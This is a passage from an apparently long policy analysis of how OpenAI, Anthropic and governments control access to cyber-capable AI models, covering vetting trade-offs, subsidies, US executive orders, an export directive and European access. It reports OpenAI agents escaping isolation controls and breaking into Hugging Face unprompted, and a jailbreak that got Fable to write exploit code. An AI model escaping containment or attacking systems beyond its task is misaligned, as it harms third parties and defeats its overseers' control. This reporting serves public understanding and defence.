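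The test measures willingness to answer the kind of request that Blue is supposed to refuse, so it is a poor measure of Blue's value for everyday defence. But passing the Blue checks gains a defender almost nothing for this advanced work. By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but these figures cover both levels and don't show how many had the advanced tools. Some researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

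### A vetting example

Any screening process makes two kinds of mistake: it admits some hostile people and turns away some honest ones. An example with invented numbers shows how the two are related. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 1 per cent are hostile. Screening stops 95 per cent of the hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the honest ones. Then

hostile users admitted = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5

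honest defenders refused = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 990

The scheme admits 8,915 applicants, about one in 1,800 of whom is hostile. It rejects 1,085, and 91 per cent of those are honest, because nearly all applicants are honest defenders.

OpenAI could make the screening stricter or looser. The other two rows in this table are also invented.

| Screening | Hostile applicants stopped | Honest applicants rejected | Hostile users admitted | Honest defenders refused |
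|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80% | 2% | 20 | 198 |
| As above | 95% | 10% | 5 | 990 |
| Strict | 99% | 30% | 1 | 2,970 |

Moving from the middle row to the strict one keeps out four more hostile users but refuses 1,980 more defenders, or 495 for each hostile user. That would not be worthwhile for a model that merely explains known flaws more readily, but it might be for one that can take over a well-defended network. This is the best argument for tiers, since a single standard would be too strict for the first model or too loose for the second.

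In one respect, the calculation overstates how well the screening works. It assumes that each hostile applicant is a separate person with one attempt, but an organised group can apply under many names. If each of ten false identities has an independent 5 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

Partner-only access has a similar problem. Fifty partners with 200 users each also add up to 10,000 people. If one in 2,000 is dishonest or has lost control of an account, there are again five hostile users. The partners' employees are easier to supervise, though, and an outsider cannot join them by filling in a form. But the employees protect the systems and products of 50 organisations, while the 8,910 honest people in the tiered scheme might work for thousands.

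OpenAI's answer to vetting errors is that screening is only the first check and that monitoring can catch people who get past it. If monitoring stopped four of the five hostile users before they did any harm, the remaining risk would be small. But monitoring doesn't help wrongly refused defenders, who have to rely on the ordinary model. In OpenAI's own test, that model completed almost none of the advanced requests.

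### Reaching hospitals and water utilities

Many organisations would gain little from an account even if they passed every check. A small water utility may have nobody who can tell whether a flaw that a model reports is real, or fix it without stopping the pumps. The action plan therefore proposes to reach small hospitals, school districts, water utilities and town governments through intermediaries. These include industry bodies, security vendors, programmes supported by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and managed security providers, which protect other organisations' networks for a fee.

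The utility might hire a managed security provider that OpenAI has approved. With permission, the provider's staff use the model to examine the utility's systems, confirm which findings are real, and test the fixes. The utility receives repairs and advice without having to operate the model.

OpenAI forbids users in Trusted Access for Cyber to extend their access to outside customers or build it into products for them, so security companies need a separate arrangement. In August, OpenAI expanded one that lets these companies put its models into the products and services they already sell (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* reports that 16 major vendors had joined. By 3 September, the partners were announcing more than 35 products and services.

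On that day OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, which it aimed for defenders to use up within six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, maintainers of open-source software and others with little money for security. OpenAI planned to start in the United States and extend the offer to other countries within weeks. OpenAI's commitment is ten times the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered its first partners. Most of OpenAI's commitment is access rather than cash (Exame, *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa*, 2026), so its value depends partly on OpenAI's prices.

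The offer also includes training. OpenAI began a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends warnings to thousands of American public bodies and helps them during attacks. A first group of public-sector and water-system defenders would get Daybreak with guided instruction and hands-on help. Earlier, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical assistance. It says teams used this support to find and fix flaws without interrupting the water supply.

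The weak point in this route is the provider. TechInformed observes that the route moves much of the work of oversight from OpenAI to the providers, whose tools attackers already abuse. Providers often manage their clients' machines through remote-control software. In a 2026 report by the security company Guardz, abuse of such software was the largest campaign against computers and other devices, accounting for 26 per cent of detections. An attacker who broke into a provider could reach many clients at once and might also find a permissive model there to help with the rest of the attack.

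OpenAI responds by requiring stronger security from users with more access and monitoring their accounts. Monitoring should reveal when a provider's account suddenly behaves differently, but OpenAI cannot easily confirm that every client has agreed to every test. Withholding the model from providers would not remove the danger, because small utilities already rely on them. An attacker who took over a provider could still reach its clients, and the provider would have weaker tools for defending them.

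### After the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then parts of Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes in *The Defender's Window* that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with stolen login details that were already on the internet.

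Checking users could not have prevented this. Partner-only and tiered access both try to keep dangerous models away from people with bad intentions, but here the user was the developer itself, which had no wish to attack anyone. The breach also undermined OpenAI's April expectation that versions of its existing safeguards would be sufficient for its coming, more powerful models. Brockman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world and was strengthening its safety requirements.

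In early August OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because its hacking abilities had reached the Critical level in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Critical is the level above High in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and limited Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported at the time.

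This decision followed the action plan's rule that controls should become stricter as models become more capable. But it also brought OpenAI closer to the policy it had criticised in April. OpenAI now accepted that a developer should first release a model's most dangerous functions to a few users, and it disagreed with Anthropic mainly about where to set the threshold and how quickly to admit others. Meanwhile, OpenAI was widening access below that threshold, announcing GPT-5.6-Cyber only days after delaying Astra.

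OpenAI was similarly cautious in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which it released first to a limited number of Red customers. OpenAI said the model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra did not refuse. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that OpenAI added further identity and account checks and made the model contact the company more often when a request involved high-risk behaviour. OpenAI also tested the model during training in a simulation of the Hugging Face incident and added monitoring for signs of rule-breaking by the model. These last two measures address the model's own conduct, which matters even when the user is trustworthy.

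### What OpenAI wants from governments

OpenAI also sought wider support for its policy by publishing an open letter on 27 August, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which warned that attacks using AI would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. More than 150 organisations had signed when TechInformed published *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The signatories ask governments to expand trusted-access programmes faster and to pay for the defence of essential services that cannot afford it. They ask AI companies for money, training and practical help.

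OpenAI lists Anthropic and Hugging Face among the signatories. Anthropic thus endorsed wider trusted access about six weeks before it opened its own three-tier programme to applications. Its signature does not settle the argument between the two companies, because the letter does not specify how strict the checks should be or who should make the decisions.

In April OpenAI had asked governments mainly to share information, identify the sectors most in need and coordinate the response to attacks. Its 21 October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, went further and asked governments to impose security requirements. Everyone involved with advanced models would have to secure the systems they control, including developers, companies that host the models, companies that build services on them, and users. OpenAI also wanted governments to encourage investment in security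 and strengthen public institutions. Part of the work would be to fix decades-old problems such as insecure software, weak control over who can log in to what, and too little money for maintenance and recovery.

OpenAI cited its own agents' breach of Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. The proposed duty on hosting companies could also fill a gap in OpenAI's tiers, which can't restrict access to other developers' open-weight models. A government could set rules for services that run those models for customers, but enforcing such rules on people who run models on their own computers would be much harder.

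### The seller's interest

OpenAI earns money when defenders use its models, so a policy of giving them to as many defenders as possible is also a sales plan. The timing adds to this suspicion, since OpenAI announced the $1 billion offer a week after the letter that warned of worse attacks. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told CPO Magazine that many of the companies behind the letter make billions of dollars from the security community and should have gone much further. He saw some force in only one recommendation, which was to share more openly the methods and technical clues defenders use to recognise an attack.

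As evidence that it isn't interested only in sales, OpenAI can point to the subsidy and to its advice to defenders, some of which does not favour its own products. The letter recommends cheaper models for broad coverage and the most advanced ones only for the hardest problems. Brockman tells readers that there are many competing tools and that the choice of tool matters less than using a capable one soon. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra and restrict its strongest functions is better evidence. A company interested only in sales would have avoided both steps for as long as it could, though OpenAI took them after a very public failure.

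The suspicion is hard to dispel because OpenAI sets the criteria, judges the applicants and measures its models' refusals with its own test. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over its programme, but OpenAI's action plan contains no similar proposal for decisions about access. The subsidy could also bring OpenAI paying customers. If defenders use it on schedule, it will run out around March 2027, and a water utility that depends on Daybreak by then will have to pay for it, find another sponsor or do without.

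## What the United States government has done

The Trump administration has used existing powers, rather than a new law, to influence who gets cyber-capable AI. Some of its measures help more defenders get the models, while others limit access to users the government has approved. It took measures of both kinds within two weeks in June 2026.

### Testing models before release

On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release and continue studying them afterwards. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by its parent institute, NIST, developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. With full safeguards, a model's refusal would hide what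 it could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The agreements do not favour either policy, since a test result can justify restricting a model or releasing it. The announcement describes voluntary product improvements and mentions no power to stop a release, but the government learns what a model can do early enough to object.

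The government also tested a model without giving it to the agencies that most needed it. In April CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview, but CISA, which helps civilian agencies and essential services defend themselves, had no access, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration had reduced CISA's capacity over the previous year, but it was unclear whether that explained the delay. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, was already using Mythos, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

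The White House also rejected Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations with access to the model, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June, but only after weeks of work with the government and others.

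### The order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic announced that expansion, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so most of this order's effect on AI companies depends on the companies' cooperation.

The order's main category is the "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold. Several agencies were to design a classified process for measuring those capabilities and setting the threshold. The NSA director then decides which models are covered, after consulting officials including the national cyber director, the president's adviser on cybersecurity, and the head of CISA. The agencies may share their assessments with developers where appropriate.

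Secrecy has an advantage, because a published test could show attackers which skills to look for and let developers train their models to it. But a company cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered, and no outsider can check that the NSA treats competitors alike. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public.

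The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers, and Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* gives the deadline as 1 August. A developer could ask whether a model under development is covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners" and work with the government to choose those partners.

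The government's period of up to 30 days comes before the first partners get the model, although some accounts of the order describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer finished a covered model on 1 September, the government might have it to itself until the end of the month. The first hospitals or software makers would get it in October, and the public would get it later. If rivals would match Anthropic's model in 6 to 12 months, as the company estimates, a full 30 days would take up between a twelfth and a sixth of the time partners had to get ahead of attackers. The real loss could be smaller, since developers need some of that time for their own tests anyway, and government agencies can use it to repair their own systems.

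This part of the order makes partner-only access a standard first step and gives the government a say in who the partners are. Another part, closer to tiered access, directs the Department of Homeland Security to work through CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of essential services get AI tools for defence. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, many of which OpenAI's action plan also proposed to reach, through intermediaries. The tools may include covered models "where appropriate". Trump gave the agencies no new money for this, but he told the budget office to find out whether existing grants could pay for work on AI that detects vulnerabilities. He also told the personnel office to expand hiring of security specialists and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

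### The clearinghouse

The order gives the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. AI companies and operators of essential services can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm they are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

This could help the maintainers who could not keep up with Anthropic's reports. Suppose three companies use their models to search the same free software library, and all find the same flaw. Without coordination, the library's volunteer maintainers receive three reports and must read and reproduce each one before they discover that all describe the same flaw. A clearinghouse could send them one confirmed report with a suggested fix. It could also tell two of the companies to search elsewhere.

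A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to an intruder, though. The NSA's involvement is a further concern. The agency breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it might prefer to exploit a flaw than have the clearinghouse get it fixed. The order does not settle whether an agency may hold such a flaw back, and companies may be slower to contribute if they suspect that it can.

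### Models for the national security agencies

On 5 June Trump signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It calls for the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing procedures so they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. The aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to these agencies. For these users, the memorandum calls for wider access than either company's programme provides.

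The memorandum also tells the agencies to help willing companies protect their models from theft, for example by sharing intelligence about attackers, vetting staff and improving the security of data centres. OpenAI had asked for much the same help in its action plan.

The government and the developers disagree, however, about who controls a model after delivery. Both companies' policies depend on the developer's power to withdraw a model from a user who abuses it. Under the memorandum, a company must not be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that military and intelligence staff depend on unless the government approves. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Commanders have good reason to want this restriction on companies, because a supplier could otherwise switch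 off a system during an operation. But if someone stole an agency's account, the developer could not cut it off without the government's approval, and the agency would need its own way to detect the theft and respond.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

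The written directive from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was needed, according to News Times (2026), which draws on a copy seen by Bloomberg News. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including those working in the United States.

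Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about what led to this. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks also denied any connection with Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic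 linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials also worried that China would get hold of the model.

Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. According to Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including its own small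 Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has not published equally detailed evidence against it. If the claim is right, the jailbreak would have given a criminal little that other models did not already offer. Officials still had reason to treat a first failure as a warning, because a model as capable as Fable could do serious harm if someone found a broader jailbreak.

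A ban on foreign nationals was poorly suited to this problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, who would have kept access under the directive's wording. The directive also covered Mythos 5, the partners' version, which lacked the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Fear of Chinese access explains more of the directive's design, but a rule aimed at China did not have to include Canadian and British users.

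### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is an export regulation about goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual basis for the second ground, but it finds no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

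The harder legal question is whether a company exports anything when it lets someone use a model. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a Russian colleague in the same office, export law can treat this as an export to Russia, known as a deemed export. But a deemed export requires a release of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to say that Fable's users received one. They send questions over the internet and get answers, without ever seeing the model's trained parameters or source code.

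Past practice also favours the companies. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department took the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters did not think the department already had that power.

The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy much of Fable, so access gives away more than a single answer suggests. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. Export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make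 using a model an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the controls a week later. Anthropic did not challenge the directive's legality in its statement of 12 June. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

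### Defenders lose access

Some of the American government's own defenders lost access to Mythos 5. On 19 June the NSA told some of its analysts that they would lose the model, according to two unnamed sources cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. One of those sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An American official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams had lost access to Mythos because they had received it through Project Glasswing. Two weeks earlier Trump had ordered that no company should be able to take AI away from national security staff, but in this case his own Commerce Department had taken it away.

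It is uncertain how much losing Mythos harmed the NSA. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours, which would make the loss serious. The official who spoke to The Economist's editor said that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised test of internal networks. Even by the official's account, the NSA lost a tool it was using to find its own weaknesses, days before the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of faster AI-assisted attacks.

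Defenders outside government had less opportunity to arrange a substitute. Foreign Glasswing partners could not know when, or whether, they would get the model back. American partners also lost it, though they had done nothing to cause the shutdown. If defenders have only a few months before attackers catch up, an interruption of two or three weeks takes up a noticeable part of that time. It also gives defenders a reason not to build their work around one American model.

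### Access by government list

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a new letter, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". This partner-only access was stricter than Anthropic's in April because a government official now decided who was on the list.

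OpenAI, which had criticised such limits in April, accepted similar ones that week. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 first to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The company told the government who the customers were and called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards wider release. It also said that such reviews were not sustainable.

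Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Many of Anthropic's domestic and international Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. The company had restored it only to a set of American organisations and was discussing access for the rest with the government.

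Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks promptly, and take part in the clearinghouse. It began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft considers how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would have to do to use it, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion because older models could do the same work. An agreed scale could have helped in June, when each side was judging the danger by its own standard, but it would not have resolved a disagreement about the evidence.

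### How voluntary the framework is

Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that the government might use the early access in the June order to impose "soft mandates" or obtain concessions. The order's section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model. But this limits only that section's powers, and ten days later Lutnick required a licence under a different law.

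At a House hearing in July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path, according to S&P Global (2026). Joining the framework is still legally voluntary, but companies deciding whether to join have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

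Kessler also said that other departments had not reviewed the directive, and that no such review was required. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this does not show what CAISI advised before 12 June.

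The offices responsible for carrying out the order have changed since then. By December the administration had set up a Super Intelligence Force and removed its national cyber director, whose office has a role in the clearinghouse, the search for grants and the decisions about covered models. The FBI had also responded to AI attack tools by launching Countershift, a 90-day campaign built around six defensive shifts. CISA had to take on the job of connecting small hospitals and utilities with AI tools after earlier cuts to its capacity.

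### Too much control or too little access

The administration says it wants to avoid heavy regulation and still respond to a real danger. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues that the government should work with AI companies, "not stifle them", and that it does not pick winners and losers. But choosing trusted partners favours some companies over others, even when officials have good reasons for their choices. Voluntary agreements are quick to change, which is useful when a model's abilities can double in a few months. The government can also draw on secret intelligence about foreign hackers that no company has.

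Critics of the government's control over access object most to how it makes decisions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone. In a letter of 18 June that the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published, members of Congress told the Commerce Department that its action raised important questions for the whole American AI industry. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company offering security tools through the cloud. This concern remains even though the controls were lifted, and the law firm Spencer Fane doubts that the matter is closed, as the title of its *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) indicates.

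Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, worries more that defenders will not get the models soon enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, he cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind America's. He argues that the United States should use that time to get advanced tools to as many defenders as possible, and accepts that some attackers will get them too. He calls programmes such as Glasswing a strong start but doubts that AI companies preparing to go public will keep funding them at scale. He wants the government to help fund access, test neglected industrial control systems and widely used open-source software, and publish benchmarks so that buyers can compare security tools. He would also restrict China's supply of advanced chips to slow it down.

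Ferren's proposal addresses a weakness of the June order, which names small hospitals and utilities as beneficiaries but provides no new money for them. He is also willing to let some attackers gain access, which is harder to accept for the most capable models because one attacker can do great damage before many defenders have installed their patches. That risk is a reason to check users, but it does not support the directive of 12 June, which took the models from users Anthropic had already checked.

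A clear law could address much of both criticisms by setting out when the government may block a model and how defenders can qualify to use it. Anthropic has asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Kessler expected more rules on releasing such models, but when a Republican member asked whether his bureau should write more rules in advance, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

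## What European and allied governments have done

No frontier AI laboratory has its headquarters in the European Union, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*, and Britain has also turned to American companies for access to Mythos and Astra. These governments need a developer to grant them access, and the US government can still interfere with the arrangement, as it did in June 2026. Britain, the EU, NATO and Ukraine have nevertheless all obtained cyber-capable models.

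### Britain's early access

Anthropic let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test Mythos Preview in April, when most governments had no access to it. AISI had the experience to give the company an independent evaluation that few others could produce. But it could not demand access, because Britain has no law comparable to the EU's AI Act. Anthropic can therefore withhold later models from AISI, and may already have done so. An insider said in September that AISI had not received the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. AISI still had access to OpenAI's models, and in December it published its tests of two Astra versions.

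In an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats, the UK government described AISI as its source of independently verified assessments of what the models can do. Ministers can use these assessments to judge how dangerous a model is, but a British hospital that wants to use the model still needs its own access or a supplier that has it. The government mostly offers such organisations advice. Aspen Digital, an American policy programme, mentions a list of questions from the National Cyber Security Centre for anyone considering using AI to search their network for flaws. It also cites a case study in which AISI used frontier models to confirm mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems, at fairly low cost.

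Britain also plans to run AI defences itself. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, lists the sums in the October budget:

- £120 million over four years for AISI.
- £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to hunt for vulnerabilities.
- £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure networks.
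- £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will deal with threats from AI agents acting on their own.

Galbraith (2026) writes in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the success of Cyber Shield and its companion programme, NERV, depends on execution as well as technology. If the agents run on American models, success will also depend on Britain keeping its access to those models.

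The UK government's current plan for public services is the *Government Cyber Action Plan*, which ministers published on 6 January, three months before Anthropic announced Mythos. It has £210 million and a new Government Cyber Unit to coordinate how departments manage risks and respond to incidents, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New cyber action plan to tackle threats and strengthen public services*. In the plan, the government concedes that it will miss its earlier target of making all its organisations resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030, according to techUK's *Government sets out refreshed plans to strengthen public sector cyber security*. The first phase, which runs until April 2027, sets up the unit and clarifies who is responsible for what. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task a model can complete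 doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, the length will grow about ninefold between the plan's publication and the end of the first phase.

A separate National Cyber Action Plan is meant to protect the wider economy. Martin reports that it was first due by the end of 2025 but was still unpublished in late November 2026, when officials were aiming for 9 December. By then, the UK government (2026) had promised £90 million over three years to strengthen cyber resilience, including among smaller businesses, and had asked companies to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would place firmer duties on essential services, is not expected to take effect until 2028. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned in November that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on its critical infrastructure within two years, which means they could come before the bill takes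 effect.

### What the Five Eyes agencies asked of boards

On 22 June the heads of six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published a joint warning to company leaders. Two of the agencies were from the United States, and one each from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

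They told boards to treat cyber risk as a responsibility of their own, give their security chiefs authority and resources, and make sure that controls would work during a real incident. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) adds that companies risk financial loss, exposed data and regulatory penalties as well as disruption. The joint statement recommends five practical steps:

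- Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside, and limit access to the rest.
- Install security updates faster, especially on operational systems that organisations update rarely.
- Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
- Restrict who can log in to critical systems, require strong authentication and review permissions regularly.
- Assume that breaches will happen, and practise containing them and recovering.

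The agencies admit that none of these steps is new. They also set no deadline. Their "months" refers to how quickly AI is advancing and how soon a company's assumptions about risk may go out of date. A company can tighten logins within months, but replacing a factory's control system may take years, and until then the company can only isolate the old one.

The statement urges defenders to use AI because attackers already do, but it does not explain how they should obtain the best models. The omission was awkward on 22 June, because the American directive still barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and two of the six signatories worked for the government that imposed it. Still, the five steps are sound advice even for defenders without either model, and many organisations would gain more from following them than from receiving a list of new flaws they lack the staff to fix.

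### The EU's five-month wait

The EU wanted Mythos for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, which supports national authorities and EU institutions. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined to attend a parliamentary hearing, saying the invitation came at short notice.

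OpenAI approached the EU through George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the company's talks. He wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to offer access to OpenAI's new cyber model, and said the company had also begun contacting member states, IAPP reports. OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer access while its competitor was refusing to, but the offer was still useful to the EU.

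Anthropic made its own offer at the end of May, after Commission officials had visited San Francisco. ENISA would become the first EU body in Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the agency could not use the model until the EU created a secure mechanism for access, as Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains, and the two sides agreed on terms.

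heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one question was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. If ENISA used Mythos to examine EU institutions' software, Anthropic, which is subject to American orders, would hold 30-day records of that traffic, and these could describe unrepaired flaws.

The US directive of 12 June then added to the delay. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use it only for defence and does not have Mythos 5.1.

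ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release. Access to Mythos took five months, a difference that favours OpenAI's policy but overstates its advantage. Anthropic offered access about eight weeks after announcing Mythos, and the other 14 weeks went on negotiating terms and dealing with the consequences of the directive. OpenAI was also limiting Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers at the time, so ENISA's quick access may not have included them. The delay still mattered, because ENISA spent more than three months of a short head start waiting for a model Anthropic had already offered it.

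### What EU law can and cannot obtain

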